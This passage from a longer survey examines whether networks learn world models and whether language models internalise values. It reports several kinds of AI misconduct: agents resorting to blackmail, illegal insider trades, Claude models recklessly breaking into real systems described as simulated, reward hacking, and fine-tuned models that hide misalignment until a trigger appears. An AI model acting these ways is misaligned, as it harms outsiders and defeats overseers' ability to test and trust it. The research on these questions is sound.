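Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) responded directly to the planet experiment in *From Kepler to Newton*, tracing the network's failure to three choices in how it was built and trained.

The first was how it received numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but their tokens start out unrelated, so the network has to learn from the data that they are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found a linear map from the trained network's tokens to the true coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. On that map, a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds.

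Fewer bins make the map easier to learn. In small networks trained on simple waves, the part of the variation that the map failed to explain followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Using an eighth as many bins therefore cuts the unexplained part about sixteenfold. But if there are too few bins, the predictions become too coarse.

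The poor map may not have caused the failure. The original network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have distinguished neighbouring bins. It may have stored the finer detail in a form that a linear map can't recover, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

They avoided bins by feeding the coordinates in as ordinary numbers. But this let small errors grow when the network used its own predictions as input for further ones, until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the best network that used bins.

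It still represented force only roughly. The third change was to limit how much of the past the network could see. In Newton's mechanics, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one, if the time between them is short:

r_next ≈ 2 r_now − r_before + a Δt²

where r is the planet's position, Δt is the time step and a is the acceleration due to gravity, which has a strength of 1/r² in the units of the experiment. Suppose a planet on a circle of radius 1 was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), one step of 0.2 later. If it kept going in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is back on the circle.

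Alternatively, a network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can use Johannes Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. It can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both methods:

| Positions the network can see | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
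| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

At lengths in between, the network gradually shifted from one description to the other. The networks that saw more of the past seemed to have learned less about gravity, but they predicted better, probably because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

### Does the repaired network use Newton's law?

Liu and colleagues didn't fine-tune their networks to predict forces, which was the test the original network had failed, so nobody knows whether the network with two positions would have learned Newton's law from a few examples. Their task was also simpler because every star had the same mass and the planets' masses played no part, so the network couldn't have learned how force depends on mass.

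The probe results for force are also less impressive than they look. The equation above can be rearranged as

a ≈ (r_next − 2 r_now + r_before) / Δt²

which is just a weighted sum of three positions. If the activations contain the two input positions and an accurate prediction of the third, a linear probe can recover the direction and size of the pull along each axis, even if the network never computed a force. This is close to one of the easy cases that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg exclude from their definition of a world model. It doesn't explain how the probe also read the overall strength of the force, which isn't a weighted sum of positions.

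A perfect probe score doesn't show that the network predicts the next state correctly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. They gave a planning program the exact state of the cart and pole, then added errors to the rule it used to predict the next state. Probes still read the state perfectly, but the program got worse at the task. They recommend comparing the representation a system predicts several steps ahead with the one it forms when it sees what actually happened.

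Changing the conditions would be a better test of the planet networks. None of the orbits in Liu and colleagues' training data went further than 3.6 units from the sun. The pull on a planet at 5 units should be 1/25, or 0.04, and a network that has learned the law should predict that planet's path as well as it predicts closer ones. For the network that takes 100 positions as input, a tester could give the planet a push halfway through the sequence. Newton's law still applies after the push, but no single ellipse fits the positions before and after it.

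Researchers have gone further with a simpler system, the oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring. In a study described by IAIFI, a US research institute for physics and AI, they trained transformers on oscillators and required two kinds of correlation and two kinds of causal evidence before concluding that a network used a particular method. They found that the transformers used the matrix exponential, a standard formula that provides an exact shortcut from an oscillator's current position and velocity to those at any later time.

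Kepler's ellipses are another. For one undisturbed planet and its star, they give the same orbit as Newton's law, without calculating a force. Yet a tester looking only for Newton's law would find no sign of it in a network that used them, and might conclude that the network had nothing but heuristics. A failed search for one world model is therefore weak evidence against others. (Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in their own repaired networks, so this doesn't show that the original network used them.)

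In the February 2026 blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that several world models can be equally good when a system has only one task. Ellipses are enough for single planets but fail for chaotic systems, while Newton's laws cover both, so training on more varied problems should favour Newton's laws. This fits badly with the published abstract of *From Kepler to Newton*, which states that learning is "impossible" without the right inductive biases. The paper's experiments don't establish that these biases are necessary, because they didn't include more varied training.

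But if any structured account of a network's behaviour counts as a world model, no result could show that a network lacks one. The ellipse is a fair candidate because Liu and colleagues named its parameters, measured them, and can say where it should fail.

### New cities on an old map

A network can also have the right world model but not use it when learning something new. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two cities are. The questions identified each city only by an ID number. The network learned all seven tasks, and the main directions of variation in its activations formed a recognisable map of the world.

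Park then invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on 100,000 examples of one task that included them. He mixed in some of the original training data to prevent forgetting, along with a small set of examples from the other tasks. A network that placed the new cities on its map should have been able to answer every kind of question about them. The network improved on all the tasks after fine-tuning on angles, but after fine-tuning on distances it could use the new cities only for distances.

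Distance even interfered with other tasks. When Park fine-tuned on two tasks at once, pairs that included distance did worse than the better of the two tasks alone. He then trained a linear probe on the old cities and used it to locate the new ones. Its errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning had included distances. A network that had the new cities in its original training data placed them as accurately as any others, so the larger errors weren't due to the cities' position in the ocean.

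So fine-tuning can store new facts separately from a map that the network already has and uses. This makes negative results from the inductive bias probe weaker evidence that a network lacks a world model. When a fine-tuned network doesn't use the board, it may have no usable representation of the board, or the fine-tuning may have bypassed the one it has. The questions about disc counts suggest that the second explanation is at least partly true for Othello.

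### Large language models

Running the full inductive bias probe on a commercial language model would be expensive because it needs about a hundred fine-tuned copies. Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and the strength of the force at ten of them. The prompt asked for the other values without saying that they were forces.

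In the example the researchers print, the first known value is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵, where the squared distance from the sun is about 728. At the last position the squared distance is 657, so the inverse-square law predicts a value about 11% higher, or 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. The three models certainly knew Newton's law, which is in any physics textbook, but they didn't apply it, as with the water glasses, and most of their predictions were poor. Some of the errors may come from arithmetic, because the models also had to write out hundreds of numbers. All three models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

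*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) gave language models only examples of how an artificial system changed after each action. The models had to write a program for the system's rules, and the researchers accepted a program only if it reproduced every example. The programs from three fairly small models predicted between 33% and 43% of new cases correctly. When a model could read the rules instead, its program predicted all the new cases correctly.

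These programs were just as accurate for values ten times outside the range of the examples. A heuristic tied to the familiar range should have done worse there. The models had apparently found definite rules that fitted the examples but were wrong. The paper concludes that more informative examples would help and a bigger model wouldn't. The first claim is plausible, but the largest model had only 30 billion parameters, which is too small to support the second.

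An older experiment, *Connecting the Dots* (2024), had a more positive result. It fine-tuned a language model on distances and compass directions between known cities and a place identified only by a number. The place was Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York or Lagos, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it. When asked which city the number stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the city's country and food, which the training examples never mentioned.

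The model had evidently connected the new facts to what it already knew, which Park's network failed to do after training on distances. But it may not have used a map, since the web contains many distances from Paris to other cities, and a model that had memorised enough of them could recognise Paris from the list. A tester could rule this out by using a point in the open ocean, for which no such lists exist, and asking the model which country is nearest.

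## Values in behaviour: principle or surface cue?

Testers can reuse the test designs from physics and board games to check whether a model has internalized a value, but they usually have no answer key. Anyone can use a map to check which country is nearest to a point in the ocean, but there is no similar reference for whether a company's chatbot should tell a customer more than the company's lawyers would like.

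A model that has internalised a value keeps following it when the usual surface cues change. To make this definition exact, let m be the facts that matter to the value, c everything else about how a case looks, and a(m, c) the model's choice. The definition then requires that

a(m, c) = a(m, c′)

a(m, c) ≠ a(m′, c) when the change from m to m′ is one that should matter

For honesty, m includes whether a statement is true, and c includes whether it is polite. The first line excludes a model that tells the truth only when the truth is pleasant, and the second excludes one that gives the same reply whatever the facts are. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) call a system's choices coherent if they meet roughly these two conditions. A model that lied every time would also meet them, so the tester also has to name the value and say which choices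 are consistent with it.

The comparison with physics partly fails because reasonable people often disagree about the answers to moral questions, and sometimes about which facts are relevant, whereas the rules of Othello settle who owns each disc. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveys 69 studies of moral competence in language models and argues that there is often no single correct answer to score against. Yet 52 of those studies compared models' judgements with some reference standard. A tester can avoid the problem by using cases on which nearly everyone agrees, or by comparing a model's answers with one another, as the cannonball experiments did with people's answers.

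The other difference is that a model can represent a value correctly and not act on it. A con artist, for example, needs to understand honesty well. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a language model's grasp of moral concepts doesn't predict whether its behaviour will conform to them. A good explanation of why a lie is wrong is evidence that the model represents honesty, but only weak evidence that it will be honest.

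### The coin at the end of the level

In the simplest demonstration, the experimenters chose the goal themselves, so they could check whether the agent had learned it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and runs past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In all 100,000 training levels the coin was at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" brought the same reward.

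After the agent had trained for 200 million time steps, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not.

The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end rather than to go right. To test this, the researchers made a wall that the agent could pass through, and it went through and kept going right in all 114 cases. The system also had a critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin didn't noticeably change them. The two parts of the system had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, with the agent going right and the critic linking reward to the wall.

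An agent that only runs right will still bump into some coins. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, and their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. This sounds like partial success until one sees the baseline. A program that chose at random between three ways of moving right got the coin in 55.50%. By the measure that Garg used for Othello probes, the trained agent closed only 8% of the gap between this floor and a perfect score, and skill at avoiding monsters could explain even that. (The team was promoting its company's own remedy, and it scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, who did find that the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent unable to see it would.)

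A few conflict cases in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another team, reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The amount of variation needed differs between tasks, however. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese was spread over quite a large area in training.

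In another of their mazes, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, and training had not distinguished between the two. Likewise, we can call a chatbot's politeness a surface correlate of good answers only if someone has decided that politeness isn't what makes them good.

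### A conflict test for refusals

Chatbots refuse some requests in order to avoid harm. Harmful requests often contain words such as "poison" or "kill", so a model could learn to react to the words. A conflict test crosses alarming wording with actual harm:

| | Would cause harm | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarming wording** | "How can I poison my neighbour's dog?" | "How do I kill a program that has frozen?" |
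| **Mild wording** | "How do I get my confused aunt to sign over her flat?" | "How do I descale a kettle?" |

Suppose a model refuses the following shares of each kind. The figures are invented.

| | Would cause harm | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarming wording** | 96% | 60% |
| **Mild wording** | 30% | 2% |

Actual harm raises refusals by 36 points in the top row and 28 in the bottom row, or 32 on average. Alarming wording raises them by 66 and 58 points in the two columns, or 62 on average. The model responds to both, but about twice as strongly to the wording. An ordinary test would obscure this reliance on wording. If wording and harm agreed in 95% of its requests, the model would make the right call about 94% of the time.

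A test of over-refusal that contains only harmless requests can also mislead. Suppose the developer makes the model 40 points less likely to refuse any alarmingly worded request, so the refusal rates in the top row fall to 56% and 20%. Over-refusal has fallen by two-thirds, but the model is no better at recognising harm. Harm still adds 36 points to the refusal rate in the top row and 28 in the bottom row, as before. The model now gives less weight to wording, so it answers 44% of the harmful requests in the top row instead of 4%.

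Tests that contain only harmful requests have the opposite weakness, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. They can still supply requests for the harmful column, but a tester would need to pair each one with a lawful request in similar words. For example, *Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts* describes a method for turning court judgments into first-person stories, and then into requests for help with breaking the law or excusing it afterwards.

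A model that fails the test about the aunt's flat may not have worked out that the aunt would suffer, so the failure isn't necessarily one of values. Testers can check by asking it in a separate conversation whether the plan would hurt anyone, just as they checked that a model could count before testing its addition in base nine. If the model recognises the harm when asked but still helps with the plan, ignorance is no longer a good explanation for the failure.

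Experiments on agents suggest that models' behaviour depends partly on wording that should make no difference. Libert and colleagues cite Sehwag and colleagues (2025), who found that giving software tools more innocent-sounding names made models significantly more likely to behave dangerously, for instance in tasks about making chemical weapons. They also cite Lynch and colleagues (2025), who tested whether models would resort to blackmail. Calling the model "the AI system" instead of using a name changed the rate of blackmail more than removing the explicit conflict between the model's goal and its situation did.

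Libert and colleagues also studied an existing scenario in which a model that trades shares has the chance to use inside information. Paraphrasing the scenario changed the rate of illegal trades by up to 88.7 percentage points. Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also mattered. Raising it from 0 to 0.6 increased DeepSeek V3.1's rate of illegal trades from 5.3% to 53.3%. Three other models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS, practically never traded illegally at any temperature. They may have been following a firm principle, or they may have recognised a well-known test, because researchers had published the scenario by 2024. Testing them on the same offence in a new setting would help to distinguish these explanations.

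### Moral answers by imitation

Language models are trained on a great deal of moral advice, so they may be able to produce good answers by imitation. Haas and colleagues (Nature, 2026) call this the facsimile problem. As Libert and colleagues summarise it, a model may copy the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Such a model would resemble a lookup table for tic-tac-toe, but no table could cover every moral question, so the imitation should fail on some of them.

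Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them because of the considerations that matter). Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, described their proposed tests to his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026). One kind of test uses questions that no model can have seen, written so that guessing what people want to hear leads to the wrong answer. An example in the paper involves artificial insemination and a complicated family relationship. Such a case can share much of its vocabulary with descriptions of incest, so a model that relies on the vocabulary will object to incest that hasn't occurred.

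Other tests add, remove or change details in a question. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but most people would excuse a lie that protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer when the party is added but not when the day changes, which would meet the two conditions in the definition above. Testers should also vary the wording and the format of the answer. These tests need agreement on which details matter. The researchers accept that this varies between cultures and suggest that different cultures may need separate tests.

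Most tests tell the model which facts matter, so they reveal little about whether it can identify those facts itself. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, only one of the 69 studies gave models raw information and left them to find the moral issue in it. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more before judging.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested what happens without this help. In their first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about 12 published cases, including a famous one about a man who can't afford a drug for his dying wife. In the second, the researchers used 12 new cases, removed morally loaded language and left in irrelevant details. Nearly 600 people in each experiment compared pairs of answers without doing any of the tasks themselves. The researchers report each model's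 strength as a number β, which gives its chance of beating the human answer as

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

The table shows this chance for the question of which answer best identified the morally important features. A dash means no statistically significant difference from people.

| | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 58% | – |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 54% | 47% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 53% | 41% |
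| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | – | 45% |

No model was significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant features of the published cases, but three were significantly worse on the new ones. They had no such trouble giving reasons for the features they picked out or drawing a conclusion from them. The models seem to have been better at moral argument than at identifying the features relevant to it.

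The reversal could come from a loss of memorised answers or a failure to find the relevant facts, because the new cases were both unfamiliar and cluttered. Testing the new cases with the important facts highlighted would separate these explanations. There is also some doubt about the judges, who didn't rate professional philosophers' answers above those of ordinary people. Philosophers may be no better at this, or the judges may have been responding to something other than moral quality, such as style. All six models are also now old.

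### The same dilemma in different words

Coherence tests don't require anyone to judge which choice is morally right. Libert and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as agents in three dilemmas. In one, a chemical leak is developing, and the agent has orders to wait for legal review. In another, the agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer wants a direct answer about how a financial company uses personal data, but the company prefers that the agent send a link. Both choices are defensible in each dilemma, so they scored only how consistently each model chose.

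They wrote five paraphrases of each dilemma and five levels of severity. The proposed price, for instance, rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Each model faced every combination 100 times. Stability measures how little the choices vary between paraphrases. Monotonicity measures whether rising severity moves the choices in one direction. If p₁ to p₅ are the rates of choosing one option at the five levels, it is

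M = |p₅ − p₁| / (|p₂ − p₁| + |p₃ − p₂| + |p₄ − p₃| + |p₅ − p₄|)

apart from a correction for chance. Rates of 10%, 30%, 20%, 60% and 80% cover 90 points in total to make a net move of 70, so M is about 0.78. A model that never turned back would score 1, wherever along the scale it changed its mind.

Monotonicity was generally high, which suggests that the models were responding to severity, as they should. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma scored below 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. But the models also responded to wording, which shouldn't matter. For eight of the nine models, paraphrasing alone moved the choice by more than 50 points at a single level of severity in at least one dilemma. The largest shift was 99 points.

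Libert and colleagues conclude that a system like this can't adhere to any alignment target. That seems too strong, because the dilemmas were designed to have two defensible answers. When a decision-maker finds two options about equally good and chooses with little randomness, a very small influence can switch it from nearly always choosing one to nearly always choosing the other. A 99-point shift therefore shows that the wording changed the choice, but not that the wording had a strong influence. Measuring how far a paraphrase moves the point at which a model's choice changes would be more informative. If a paraphrase raises the highest price at which the model recommends the upgrade from 10 dollars to 12, little is wrong. If the limit rises from 10 dollars to half a pension, the wording has overridden the customer's interests.

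The researchers also included versions with a clear answer, in which everyone affected and everyone in charge preferred the same option, to avoid mistaking rigidity for principle. In the original dilemma about personal data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time and received a perfect score for decisiveness. But it sometimes still disclosed them when the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Overall, it chose the better option in about 72% of the clear-answer versions. A model that valued informing the customer would have stopped disclosing the details, so part of its consistency probably came from a rule about disclosure. GPT-5.4 chose erratically in the original dilemma but always chose the better option when the answer was clear.

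A model's success on one dilemma was also a poor predictor of its success on the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a combined score of 0.99 out of 1 for the chemical leak but only 0.21 for personal data. Three dilemmas are too few to show which of these scores is typical.

### Do the preferences fit together?

Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models have coherent values. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. A utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the model prefers it, fitted the choices well. If a model preferred A to B and B to C, it usually preferred A to C. Larger and more capable models were more coherent.

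Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that real values should carry over to new choices. A model that would rather a village got a clinic than a library should also choose a better clinic over the library. The researchers took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passes for one outcome and one alternative if it never chooses the outcome less often as the outcome improves.

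On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. When they compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they weren't confused about which version was better. A model could therefore prefer the better clinic to the ordinary one and the ordinary one to the library, but the library to the better clinic. As with the human conjunction test, we can see that these answers are inconsistent without knowing the right values.

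Written reasoning usually helped, and size didn't reliably help. The table gives the percentage of tests passed:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4-Nano** (smallest) | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| **GPT-5.4-Mini** | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| **GPT-5.4** (largest) | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| **GLM-4.5** | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. A version of GLM-4.5 without any training as an assistant had the lowest score in the study, 10.1%. Yet a curve that never falls explained 96.4% of the variation in its choices, one of the best fits in the study. So Mazeika and colleagues seem to be right that the preferences have a direction, and Ajayi and colleagues that the finer order is unreliable. It is less clear whether larger models are more coherent. The closest comparison is between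 the three GPT-5.4 models, but the smaller ones may have learned from the largest. Two small models from other developers, Ministral-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, passed about as often without reasoning (58.2% and 60.0%) as the largest GPT-5.4 did with it. Coherence therefore doesn't always grow with size, though these results don't rule out a broader trend.

Both studies used forced choices between two statements. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' stated values shift with the format of the question. Haas and colleagues mention a case in which models reversed their answers to the same questions when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of picking from a list. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that subtle changes to the answer labels can alter the conclusions about whom a model would save in traffic dilemmas.

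This contradicts Mazeika and colleagues less directly than it seems to. A model could rank A above B above C whenever it picks from a list, and C above B above A whenever it writes an essay. Each ranking would be coherent, and a utility function would fit it. Coherence within one format therefore can't show that a model has the same values across formats, as it would if it had internalised them.

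Length matters too. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared models' choices in 1,360 everyday dilemmas with the longer answers they gave to the same dilemmas. For the longer answers, the researchers asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments with the most important values first, and used the order to infer what the model preferred. The two sets of preferences were only weakly correlated, and training the models to follow human preferences improved this modestly. But neither measure is exact, and errors in measurement weaken any correlation. The highest correlation one can expect to see is

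√(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

so with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, even identical values would produce a correlation of only about 0.63. The models were also small, with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Translating a question seems to change only its surface. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in six languages and compared their judgements with those of people who had answered in the same language. The agreement scores (maximum 1) were 0.75 for English, 0.63 for Spanish, 0.62 for Chinese, 0.57 for Russian, 0.47 for Arabic and 0.32 for Hindi. The models' explanations varied less. In the model the researchers examined most closely, reasoning about overall consequences was the most common kind in every language except Hindi.

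These scores don't measure inconsistency directly. A model that gave the same verdict in every language would still get different scores if people's verdicts differed, and its scores may also differ because it understands Hindi less well. It also isn't obvious that a model should give the same verdict in every language. If someone asks in Hindi what they owe their parents, the language is a clue to which customs apply, and a good adviser might use it. But the language should make no difference when the question is a translated story about named people in a named town. The translated cases are therefore the better test, and the models' judgements differed between languages on those too.

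### What models say and what agents do

All of these tests examine either a verdict or a single decision, whereas an agent uses tools and makes many decisions over a longer task. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same value conflicts both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out. The models showed strikingly different priorities in the two forms.

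Each of the full benchmark's 4,335 tasks sets two values against each other without mentioning the conflict. A language model scores everything the agent does, using criteria that psychologists checked. The results also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and changed even more when the researchers added written instructions meant to steer the agent. So these values belong to the whole system, and a developer who tests only the model may miss some of them.

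Some of the gap between words and actions could come from the measurements, because picking an option and carrying out a task are scored differently. One possible example is privacy, which ranked last or second to last for all 14 models in one set of values about everyday life. The models may all give privacy low priority, but the tasks may also have made it unusually hard to protect.

Other evidence also suggests that a model's refusals can depend on a surface cue, such as whether the setting looks like a chat. Snoswell and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues, *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*. If training a chatbot to refuse had given it a general aversion to causing harm, the aversion should have survived the move from a chat window to a web browser.

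### A simulation that was real

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents that served as an unplanned conflict test. In cybersecurity tests of its Claude models, the instructions described the environment as simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. In most such tests the description is true, so a model whose behaviour depends on whether it could harm outsiders acts the same way as one that relies on the description. In these incidents the description was false, so the two kinds of model should have behaved differently.

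Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. These findings suggest that one sentence in the instructions acted like a surface cue, influencing the models more than the evidence that contradicted it.

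But a statement about the situation is usually good evidence about it. A stunt performer who hears that a bottle is made of sugar and then smashes it over a colleague's head isn't indifferent to the colleague. The models may likewise have had a reasonable concern for outsiders but falsely believed there were none.

Falsely believing they were in a simulation would excuse the models only if they had been very sure of it. Suppose success in the exercise earns 1 point and damaging a real organisation loses 50. An agent that cares about the damage should stop once it sees more than about a 2% chance that the organisation is real, so even one that was 90% sure it was in a simulation should have stopped to check. The evidence the models discounted therefore matters more than the mistake itself. Still, we can't tell from the actions alone whether a model estimated the chance and ignored it, or never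 considered it.

Four incidents are too few to decide between these explanations, and they came to light because something had gone wrong. Four break-ins in ten comparable runs would be very different evidence from four in 10,000. The models also came from one developer and probably shared much of their training, so they aren't four independent cases. And breaking into systems was the task, so obedience and trust in the statement both made a break-in more likely.

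An experiment could show whether a model attacks because it is following a surface cue or because it misjudges the evidence that its targets are real. On a sealed network that looks real, a tester could vary what the instructions claim and how strong the contrary evidence is, and in some runs ask the model how likely the targets are to be real. If the model attacks whenever the instructions mention a simulation, even after saying the targets are probably real, it is following the cue. If it stops as soon as its estimate rises, its concern for outsiders is probably sound, and the developer should work on how it weighs evidence.

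## Values in training and in internal representations

Researchers can use fine-tuning to find out what a model groups together, as the inductive bias probe does with board positions. To test values this way, they train a model on one narrow kind of behavior and check whether its other behavior changes too. If a model that learns to overcharge customers also starts lying about the weather, it probably treats both as things a dishonest assistant does, whereas if only its prices change, it has learned a habit specific to pricing.

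### Insecure code

In the best-known result of this kind, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes, without being asked to and without mentioning them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

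Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. One used secure code in reply to the same requests. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect.

Betley and colleagues suggested that the model can explain the classroom answers without assuming bad intentions. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose training gradually shifts a model between acting as a malicious assistant and acting as a well-meaning one, according to which would better explain the examples. Then

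odds after n examples = odds before × kⁿ

where k is how many times likelier the malicious assistant is to give each answer. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and k is 10, three examples make them even. When a teacher asks for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so k is 1 and the odds never move. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it shows why the purpose of the code might matter so much.

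If that were the whole story, the classroom models should be harmless everywhere. Dubiński and colleagues checked by asking the original eight test questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a cue from the training data. For the classroom models, the cue was a note about preparing materials for a class. They tried the same approach on models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples:

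| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Insecure code for a class | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |

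For the fish recipes, the cue was a mention of the sea, so "I feel bored on a road trip" became "I feel bored on a fishing trip". The classroom result depends on the model, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the same note.

These models had learned when to misbehave as well as how. But a habit of writing insecure code can't explain the content of their answers. When asked about gender roles, for example, a classroom model replied that women belong in the kitchen. The cue seems to bring out a group of bad behaviours, most of which were absent from the training data.

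Further training on good behaviour mostly hides misalignment rather than removing it. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions after further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. When Dubiński and colleagues asked for the answers as Python strings, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request. That is still low, and an ordinary safety test would miss it.

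### Learning to cheat

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but a model can learn reward hacking by itself. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in 2025, using the company's own reinforcement learning, and found that models that learned to cheat also became more broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues write that in this study, the models were still misaligned after later training on human feedback, but only in some contexts.

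This outcome depends on what the model is told about the purpose of its training. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, for instance by stating that reward hacking is allowed. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, this substantially reduced the spread to other conduct. The odds calculation may explain why, since cheating with permission is poor evidence of bad character.

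Inoculation can also turn the instruction into a cue for the trained behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that gave it Hitler's biography, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every example. Models trained without this instruction called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when tested with no instruction. Most models trained with it rarely or never did so in the same test, but they did so nearly 100% of the time when given the training instruction. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. These models were responding to the instruction's words more than its meaning, so the cue was a surface correlate.

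Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts, while these models learned from answers written by others. To see whether this matters, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. On the general test questions, the training instruction led to misaligned replies 11.6% of the time when the model had learned from its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's. Similar instructions had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. Inoculation may therefore work better in Anthropic's setting than the Hitler experiment suggests, but it probably isn't a complete remedy.

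### Examples and reasons

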